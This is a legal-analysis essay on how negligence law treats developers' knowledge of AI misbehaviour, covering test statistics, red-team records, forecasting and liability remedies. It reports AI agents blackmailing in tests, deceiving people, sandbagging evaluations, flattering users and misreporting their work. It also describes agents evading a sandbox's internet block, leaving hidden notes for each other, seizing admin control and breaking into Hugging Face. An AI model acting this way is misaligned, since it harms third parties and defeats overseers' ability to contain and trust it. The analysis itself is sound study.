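Car makers can look up how often people crash, but nobody has comparable records of how often agents end up in Alex's position. If it happens in one session out of 10 million, a model that has 10 million sessions a day and resorts to blackmail in 96% of such cases would blackmail somebody about 350 times a year. If it happens in one session out of 10 billion, the same model would do so about once every three years. A developer could truthfully say that it didn't know which rate was closer to the real one.

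A contrived test can therefore make a kind of harm foreseeable without showing that it is likely. Under *Hughes*, it is enough that the developer could have foreseen that an agent with access to private messages might use them to coerce someone, even if it could not have foreseen Kyle, the affair or the replacement. After Anthropic's tests, a reasonable developer could not have dismissed that risk as far-fetched, which is the standard in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*. The uncertainty about how often this happens helps the developer more on the question of breach, because it is hard to justify an expensive precaution against something that may almost never happen. But a developer could cheaply make an agent wait for approval before it sends certain messages, and Anthropic advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight.

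The evidence is stronger because the result did not depend on every artificial detail of the tests. Some models misbehaved when they faced only the threat of replacement or only the conflict of goals. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident in which, as in the tests, an agent tried to coerce a person who was in its way, though there was no affair or impending shutdown. A man who helps maintain the software library matplotlib rejected some code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

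Courts should be more cautious about the exact rates. For their 2026 report, Lynch and colleagues searched simulated workplaces for serious failures, and found models secretly altering work they objected to and helping users conceal fraud. In one scenario, one model secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures. They had adjusted the scenario to suit some of the models, so another model's low rate might only mean that they had not found the version that would make it fail.

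### What METR found inside the companies

Evidence from real work avoids much of this difficulty. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a large collection of such evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The incidents it considered came from public reports, the companies themselves, and cheating on METR's own tasks. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and synthetic demonstrations of misalignment, as its *Progress Report March* (2026) explains.

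METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It also concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

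These findings would help the architecture firm whose agent deleted its backups to make room for an upgrade. The agent exceeded its authority to finish a hard task, and METR found that agents routinely do this. A developer that had supplied incidents to METR would have had actual knowledge of similar behavior by its own models, and it could not dismiss the evidence as something experimenters had contrived.

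Someone injured by an agent seeking power would have less evidence that the harm was foreseeable, since METR knew of no egregious case in real use. But METR's conclusion about ability and motive is still notice of a risk, and the forecast strengthens that notice for later conduct. A company that read the report in May and gave its agents much wider access in the autumn could not reasonably assume that the limits METR found in the spring still held.

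### What a clean test leaves open

Often a developer will have tested for the behavior and found nothing. Suppose that it ran 3,000 trials and the model never misbehaved. If the true rate per trial is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

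(1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001.

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in no more than about 0.1% of sessions like those in the test. If users start 10 million sessions a day, that still allows up to about 10,000 sessions with misbehavior a day. For tests of other sizes, the developer can approximate the upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

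| Trials with no misbehavior | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Events a day this allows in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero. The limits also hold only if the test resembles real use, and running more trials won't correct for a test that doesn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports, for example, that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

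A clean result is evidence that the developer took care, because the developer tested for the behavior and had reason to think it was rare. But the result does not show that the behavior was unforeseeable. A developer that tests for blackmail has already thought of it, and 3,000 clean trials do not rule out a rate that would be alarming in a widely used product.

The clean result therefore matters mainly to the question of breach, where both sides may be able to use it. Suppose that each event costs a user $40 on average and that a precaution would cost $200,000 a day. At the upper limit of 10,000 events a day, the expected loss is $400,000 a day, and the developer should have taken the precaution. But the upper limit is a pessimistic estimate. A common convention counts zero observed events as half an event, which gives about 1,700 events a day and an expected loss of $68,000. On that estimate,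 the developer could reasonably have gone without the precaution. A court would have to decide which estimate a reasonable developer would have used, given everything else the developer knew about the model.

### Forecasting what happens after release

Researchers have tried to learn more from tests of this size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that a model may answer the same question differently each time. If testers ask once, a question that produces a dangerous answer one time in a thousand will usually look just like a question that never does. So the researchers measured the chance of a bad answer to each question, which they called its elicitation probability. If *n* users each ask one question, the chance of at least one bad answer is

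1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>),

which is the formula for the home agent's mistakes, except that each question has its own probability.

Most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective questions, and a small test may not include them. The researchers estimated how bad they would be by converting each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Theory suggests that at the high end, the logarithm of the share of questions that score above *ψ* falls roughly along a straight line:

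log *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*.

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the small test and extended it to predict the score of the worst question in a much larger set.

The forecasts were useful but rough. When the researchers used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also predicted how often a model would choose answers such as avoiding its own shutdown when companies gave it different instructions. Those predictions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but the questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and the model might behave differently in open-ended work.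 The researchers did not test how accurate the forecasts are when users change their habits after release or when attackers adapt.

A tenfold error in a forecast can easily reverse a judgment about whether a precaution is worth its cost. In the home-agent example, the developer expected $6 million of fires a year and could have prevented nearly all of them with a $1 million lock. If its forecast had been ten times too low, it would have expected $600,000 of fires and wrongly concluded that the lock was not worth the money. A developer that knows its forecasts can be this far off should allow for the error, especially when the possible injury is severe.

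OpenAI has since tried to make the test resemble real use more closely. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply, and having the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for misbehavior. The company used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

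The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the method's accuracy for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's older tests, which used especially difficult prompts, did so in 7. The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think engineers can reduce.

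Overall, the simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior no better than assuming they would match its predecessor's. It did better mainly where rates had changed substantially. This makes the previous model's record important evidence for a court. If one version deceived users about its tools at a certain rate, the developer should expect a similar rate from the next version unless it has reason to think otherwise.

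OpenAI acknowledges that the method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a model handles 10 million messages a day, misbehavior at that rate would occur 50 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, so developers still need tests aimed at rare and severe harms.

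A developer that forecasts 10 cases in 100,000 and releases the model has actual knowledge that some users will experience them, so it has to defend its precautions rather than argue that the cases were unforeseeable. If it never made a forecast, a claimant could argue that reasonable care required one, even if few competitors make them. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American decision that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although tugs commonly lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

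A smaller developer without a vast store of its own conversations could replay public ones. Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still accurate enough to be useful for chatbots. The claimant's expert could run the same test after an accident to show what the developer would have found. The researchers have not shown that public data would work as well for agents.

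### Models that recognize tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But models may behave better when they recognize a test, much as drivers slow down when they see a police car, so the results could understate how often they misbehave in use. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told Claude to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved less when it stated that it was.

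Models can recognize many tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those simulated by replaying real ones, so replaying seems to remove most of the cues. These figures measure how well the model recognized tests when asked, but not how often recognizing a test changed its behavior.

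Recognizing a test might also make a model behave worse, for instance by leading it to treat an obviously invented story as a game. In the scenario where one model secretly altered its work in 11 of 20 runs, that model was also the most likely to remark that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues could not tell whether this suspicion contributed to the behavior. A developer that discounted a bad result because the model may have recognized the test would also have to discount its good results.

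A model that recognizes a capability evaluation might perform worse than it can, so a poor score does not always mean that the model lacks the capability.

A developer that knows this cannot rely on a clean test result as heavily as it could a few years ago. Reasonable care probably now includes measuring how often a model recognizes tests and comparing its behavior during tests with its behavior in realistic work. If the developer did neither, a clean result is weaker evidence of care, because the developer had reason to doubt it.

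### Acting on a bad result

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and act beyond the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) also reports that the model could go further than a user had asked and then misreport what it had done. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

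If OpenAI had released the model anyway and the model had then deleted a customer's backups, the company could hardly have argued that the harm was unforeseeable, because its own staff had seen the model exceed its instructions. It could have argued only that it had not breached its duty of care, for example by showing that it had restricted what the model could delete.

The decision shows that canceling a release is a precaution a frontier developer can take, which makes it harder for another developer with similar results to argue that commercial pressure left it no choice. It does not mean that releasing the model would have been negligent, because a company may set a stricter standard than reasonable care requires, and it may be able to make a flawed model safe enough by limiting its access. If courts treated every missed internal standard as proof of negligence, developers would have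 a reason to lower their standards.

A developer that shelves a model still knows what its tests showed. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to customers earlier in September, and the results for Astra's intended successor gave the company a reason to check whether Astra did the same things and to repeat the tests on the next model it trained.

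## Red-teaming records and internal warnings

Most warnings inside a developer are untidier than an evaluation score. A red-teamer who spends a week trying to make the home agent misbehave produces notes, screenshots and perhaps a worried message to an engineer. If the resident sues after the fire, the resident's lawyers can obtain all this through discovery, the stage before an American trial in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. (English lawyers call it disclosure.)

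Suppose a developer's red-teaming notes include an entry from March recording that the agent read a dinner invitation and preheated the oven without asking anyone. The developer can hardly claim that nobody could have imagined such a mistake, because its own tester watched the agent make it. The lawyers will then argue about who read the entry, when, and what they did next, instead of calling experts to argue about what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

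Records can also help the developer. If an engineer answered the note two days later, changed how the agent reads calendars, and reran the scenario 500 times without a repeat, the file is evidence that the company took care. A note may look much more important after a fire than it did before. If the red-teamers filed 4,000 notes that spring and marked 900 of them urgent, a court should ask whether a reasonable developer would have dealt with the oven note before the other 899.

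### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through people, so the law needs a rule for whose knowledge counts as the company's. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) mentions two doctrines courts have used to hold companies responsible. Under *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. Under senior-officer attribution, a court treats the intentions of high-level officials as the company's.

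On questions of knowledge, American courts normally apply something closer to the broader doctrine, treating a company as knowing what an employee knows if the fact matters to that employee's job. A red-teamer's job is to find misbehavior, so the company knew about the oven when the red-teamer did, even if no manager ever opened the file. The company probably would not have known if only an accountant had heard about it.

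English law has no single rule for when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), managers at an investment company had bought a large stake in a New Zealand firm without the board's knowledge. Lord Hoffmann held in the Privy Council that the company knew about the purchase. The statute required buyers to disclose such stakes promptly, and it would have achieved little if a company were treated as knowing only what its board knew. By similar reasoning, a rule that requires developers to act on dangers they discover should treat red-teamers' discoveries as the developer's own.

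Seniority matters more for punitive damages, which American courts sometimes add to compensation to punish the defendant. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, allows them against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the misconduct. A red-teamer's note may therefore be enough for compensation, but a claimant seeking punitive damages will look for evidence that the note reached an executive, such as a forwarded email.

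### Adding scattered reports together

Suppose nobody wrote such a clear note. A red-teamer saw the agent treat a calendar entry as a request, but the entry was about music. A customer-support worker logged two complaints about appliances coming on at night. An engineer knew that the latest version no longer asked for confirmation before heating anything. None of them knew what the others knew, but anyone who read all three reports would have worried about fires.

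The best-known authority for combining what different employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a criminal case that a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a second part, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank of 31 violations. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge when they divide work.

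Critics think the case supports less than this. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the decisions usually cited for collective knowledge rest on more familiar grounds, such as evidence that somebody deliberately avoided the truth. The bank's head teller, for instance, knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report the man because he was a good customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar instruction in a case about false claims by SAIC, a government contractor. The court objected that adding up employees' knowledge amounted to a loose form of constructive knowledge, and that the statute required more.

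English judges have had the same doubts about fraud. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, but the agent who recommended it to the buyer did not. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the agent's words.

These objections are much weaker in negligence. Fraud and many crimes require a guilty state of mind, which nobody has if each employee knows only an innocent fragment. Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, so the resident can argue that a careful developer would have employed somebody to read the red-team notes, complaints and engineering changes together. That person would cost $300,000 a year, while the fires in the home-agent example cost $6 million a year.

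Hindsight is a problem here too, because it is easy to combine three reports after an accident has shown which three matter. There are about 21 trillion ways to choose three reports from 50,000, but in practice a reader would sort them by subject, so a court should ask whether that sorting would have put these three together before the fire. Frontier developers also sell software that can read and sort 50,000 reports quickly, so the number of reports is a weaker excuse for them than for most companies.

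### The Ford Pinto documents

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld about $2.5 million in compensation for him and $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's $125 million.

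Ford could not plausibly have called the fire unforeseeable, because its own crash tests had shown the fuel tank failing at about 21 miles an hour. Other evidence showed that Ford had considered several fixes, most of which cost less than $10 a car. An internal report recommended postponing some fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The Court of Appeal found enough evidence that senior managers had known about the test results and gone ahead anyway, which satisfied the requirement for punitive damages.

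In another, more famous document, Ford estimated that a modification to prevent fuel leaks would cost $137 million and would prevent burn deaths, injuries and vehicle losses worth $49.5 million, counting each death as $200,000. The torts scholar Gary Schwartz explained in 1991 that the popular story about this memo is mostly wrong. Ford had prepared it for a federal regulator, it concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally rather than Pintos hit from behind, and the Grimshaw jury never saw it.

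The memo's reputation still gives a developer's lawyers reason to worry. The memo made the comparison that Learned Hand's formula requires, and a developer with millions of users can hardly make it without writing it down. But a spreadsheet that lists expected deaths beside expected savings may look callous to a jury. The Court of Appeal itself criticized Ford for balancing lives against profits, though in that case Ford knew of a grave danger and could have reduced it cheaply. A developer would be much safer with a document showing that it took the cheap precautions and explaining why it left out an expensive one.

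### The sycophancy update to GPT-4o

Testers' warnings can reach the people in charge and still not stop a release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before release.

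The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new version of GPT-4o generally did well on automated tests of its behavior, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

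Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

Suppose that on April 26 the updated model encouraged a user to stop taking a necessary medicine, and the user fell seriously ill. The testers' remark alone would be weak notice, since a model can feel off without endangering anyone. It would be stronger notice when combined with the discussions of sycophancy, the research on emotional reliance, and the new reward for pleasing users. A claimant could reasonably argue that a careful developer would have considered this evidence together and tested for sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor substitute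 because people often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model might well get good ratings.

OpenAI's position after release was stronger. It monitored the update for two days and could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong, so it had actual knowledge by then at the latest. But it acted within hours, changing the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

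OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. These promises make a vague warning from a tester harder for OpenAI to disregard. Other developers can learn from the account that training on user ratings may produce a sycophantic model.

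American courts generally do not let a claimant use later improvements as proof that the earlier conduct was careless, because doing so could discourage companies from making improvements. The rule protects OpenAI's new tests more clearly than it protects the company's explanation of what went wrong. A lawyer could therefore have reasonably advised OpenAI to publish as little as possible, even though the explanation was useful to everyone else.

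### The allegation that OpenAI compressed its testing

The longest-running dispute about OpenAI's testing concerns GPT-4o's original launch on May 13, 2024. The dispute arose in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. When they sued in August 2025, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that moving up the launch had "made proper safety testing impossible".

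The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would present a new model on May 14 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the new date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. It quotes an employee as saying that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The complaint attributes the one-week figure to unnamed reports.

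At least six other complaints filed in 2025 make similar allegations, according to Ramakrishnan. One also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the main allegation and the remark about the party. The repetition adds little evidence if the complaints rely on the same reports and the same employee.

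OpenAI denies that it was careless. In its answer to the Raine complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, it says that before release it "engaged in thorough testing, including state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that GPT-4o passed. In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said that the original complaint quoted selectively from the boy's chats. OpenAI did not argue that the danger was unforeseeable, and Ramakrishnan found no case about a dangerously misbehaving model in which the developer defended itself by calling the behavior impossible to predict or prevent.

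OpenAI's claim that the model passed and the parents' claim that the testing was inadequate could both be true. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, figures OpenAI published in August 2025 show GPT-4o scoring 100% on a self-harm test that used single prompts, but 73.5% when the test used multi-turn conversations. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. The parents argue in the complaint that OpenAI learned this either in its tests before release or in the months afterward. If OpenAI learned it after release, that knowledge would bear only on the decision to keep running the model.

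Even if the parents prove the testing took only a week, they will still have to show what more time would have revealed. Another month of single-prompt tests might have produced additional perfect scores. Their better argument is that OpenAI knew people had long conversations with ChatGPT and should have tested those, regardless of how much time it had. The allegation about Altman matters more for punitive damages, since he is plainly an OpenAI officer.

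The *First Amended Complaint* also relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission concerned the April 2025 update, which OpenAI released about two weeks after the boy's death, so it is weak evidence about the version he used. OpenAI's later remark that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" is more useful to the parents, but it leaves unclear when the discussions began.

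The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If no employee saw the flags, OpenAI lacked actual knowledge in the ordinary sense. But a company that builds software to detect a danger has a hard time explaining why it did not arrange for an employee or an automatic safeguard to respond when the software detected it.

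### The incentive not to look

Legal risk may lead developers to shorten their published lists of risks, and it also gives them a reason not to look for dangers or not to write down what they find. Ramakrishnan explains that liability adds to the commercial reasons companies already have to avoid bad news about their products. A test result may help a victim prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Regulators can demand tests and reports in other dangerous industries, such as chemicals and cars, but frontier developers face far fewer such demands.

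An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw that would cause $50 million of injuries if left unfixed. A $500,000 test would reliably find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. Victims would win in court 30% of the time if the developer had never tested, but 90% of the time if its files showed that it had found the flaw and done nothing.

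If the developer does not test, its expected liability is 0.2 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $3 million. If it tests and fixes what it finds, it expects to spend $500,000 + 0.2 × $30 million, or $6.5 million. Testing is better for society overall because it prevents $10 million of expected injuries, but the developer can expect to save $3.5 million by not testing.

Ramakrishnan describes a related problem with open models, which anyone can download and run. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show which open model the criminals used. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has logs that might show the model was used. Open release, the riskier option, can therefore leave less evidence, although choosing it without a good reason may itself be careless under negligence law.

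Employees may also worry about what happens to people who raise concerns. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety and said they feared that its communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, colleagues could become less willing to put warnings in writing.

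### What the remedies would cost

The same example can be used to compare four remedies. The amounts are the developer's expected costs in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Don't test | Test and fix | Test but don't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Courts find constructive knowledge more readily, so victims win 70% of cases without a test | 7 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Triple damages for failing to investigate | 9 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
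| Victims cannot use test records | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| The law requires an outside test | Not allowed | 6.5 | 9.5 |

Constructive knowledge already gives victims an answer in principle. The test and any repair cost less than the injuries they would prevent, so omitting them is negligent under Learned Hand's formula. Two cases support a duty to investigate. In *Vacwell*, a manufacturer lost because it had not properly searched the scientific literature. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), quoted by Ramakrishnan, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a company may not sell a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

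Victims would struggle to prove what a test would have found if the developer had run it. In the example, testing would cost the developer less than not testing only if victims won more than 65% of their cases. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let victims of plainly malfunctioning models reach the jury without further evidence of breach would help. But if courts found constructive knowledge more readily, they would sometimes hold careful developers liable for dangers that no sensible test would have revealed. Both sides would also spend heavily on experts who disagree about what the missing tests would have shown.

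A legislature could instead order extra damages when a developer that loses a case had failed to investigate or disclose the harm. Ramakrishnan considers this, and also considers extra damages for developers that never hired independent evaluators and personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. In the example, slightly more than doubling the damages would make testing worthwhile. But extra damages do little when ordinary damages would already bankrupt the company. A developer with $5 billion of assets that causes $200 billion of harm loses its $5 billion either way. Larger awards also give a developer that has already hurt somebody more reason to hide that it caused the harm. And a rule that punished every failure to discover harm would punish even companies that had searched carefully.

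Legally protecting the records of good-faith tests would more directly address developers' fear of creating evidence against themselves. A 2005 federal statute gives American hospitals similar protection by keeping many of the reports they send to patient-safety organizations out of lawsuits. Such protection would remove almost all the legal risk of testing for an AI developer, but it would also deprive victims of their best evidence and, as the table shows, weaken the developer's reason to fix the flaws it found. A legislature could restore that reason by protecting only the records of flaws that the developer promptly fixed, but then the developer's cheapest choice would again be not to test. The law therefore needs to combine protection with some penalty for failing to test.

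Under mandatory outside evaluation, the developer no longer decides whether to look for flaws. Once an evaluator has reported the flaw, the developer is better off fixing it. The main drawbacks are expense, delay, and the security risk of giving outsiders access to unreleased models. In the example, the test is worthwhile only if it costs less than $4 million, because above that the test and any repair cost more than the injuries they prevent. A company might also treat the required tests as all it has to do.

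Evaluators would have to be independent as well as competent. Ramakrishnan points out that existing evaluators rely on developers to grant access to models voluntarily, and that many were founded and are staffed by former employees of those developers, some of whom probably still own shares in their former employers. With a legal right of access, evaluators would no longer depend on developers' cooperation, but a legislature would need separate rules about shareholdings, and there may not be enough qualified people without such ties.

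Because of these costs, outside evaluation is best suited to rare dangers that could bankrupt a developer, where extra damages do the least good. Courts will probably have to rely on constructive knowledge for the far more common small failures, such as an agent that preheats an oven.

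## The warnings before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to, but OpenAI staff had seen agents behave unexpectedly during the previous two months and had twice decided that testing could continue. OpenAI later published a dated account, so we can ask what it should have foreseen on particular days.

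### What people at OpenAI saw and decided

Most of this account comes from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, 2026. Investigators reconstructed much of what happened afterward, so the table separates what the agents did from what employees noticed at the time. A dash means the report doesn't mention anyone noticing.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or decided |
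|---|---|---|
| May 8 | One tried to get around a block on internet access to finish an impossible task, and failed | – |
| May 12–13 | Some began leaving notes for one another in shared software; one used a stranger's access to Hugging Face to look for a file | – |
| May 26 | Some got around the block and reached the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and instances of forbidden internet access |
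| June 26–27 | Some took administrator-level control of a shared internal service | After an alert on June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents made the service crash | Responders found the compromise on July 5, took the service offline and made partial fixes |
| July 7 | – | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
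| July 8 | Some reached the internet again | – |
| July 11–13 | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | – |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert on July 19 led staff to connect the agents to Hugging Face on July 20; OpenAI disclosed this on July 21 |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

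OpenAI acknowledges in the report that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It says that when responders dealt with the July 5 compromise, the existence of the notes and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had not yet understood what the notes and the internet access implied for containing its models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

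Outsiders have not checked OpenAI's account of May, June and the first days of July, the period that matters most for foreseeability. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The public relies mainly on OpenAI for what happened before then, and OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff gave the advice they did. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that commentators asked why the company did not stop the test and pause training after its earlier discoveries.

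### May 1, before the known warnings

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, a sensible description of the harm would be "agents under test enter another organization's systems". This description leaves out the notes, the software flaws and the agents' reasons, which all concern the manner of the accident under *Hughes*.

Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen this kind of harm even on May 1. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests ask models to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI runs them with some safeguards off to learn the most a model can do. The technical report lists unauthorized network activity and contact with prohibited destinations among the risks that the isolated environment was meant to address. The company had also known for about a decade that models tend to find unintended ways to earn a reward. So the models were skilled at hacking and had a known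 tendency to cheat, the tests gave them a reason to hack, and OpenAI had isolated them because they might get out.

OpenAI would reply that nothing like this had ever happened. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented", and so did Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Putting a barrier around a model is also only weak evidence that a company expects it to escape, since careful laboratories isolate many things they believe are harmless.

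UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) gives this defense some support. It compares the incident to *Rylands v Fletcher*, a Victorian case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir ran through disused shafts into a neighbor's mine. The mill owner did not know the shafts connected to the mine. The post suggests that OpenAI may likewise not have been negligent if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident, and that the escape and attack may not have been foreseeable. But the publicity may have made later escapes foreseeable, because OpenAI and Anthropic now know much more about what their agents can do.

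The House of Lords still held the mill owner strictly liable. That is unlikely to help Hugging Face, because English courts have since confined the rule to escapes from land and now require the type of harm, though not the mechanism, to be foreseeable. According to the post, there is a case for a new form of strict liability for escaped agents, but judges are unlikely to create one while negligence can deal with most incidents.

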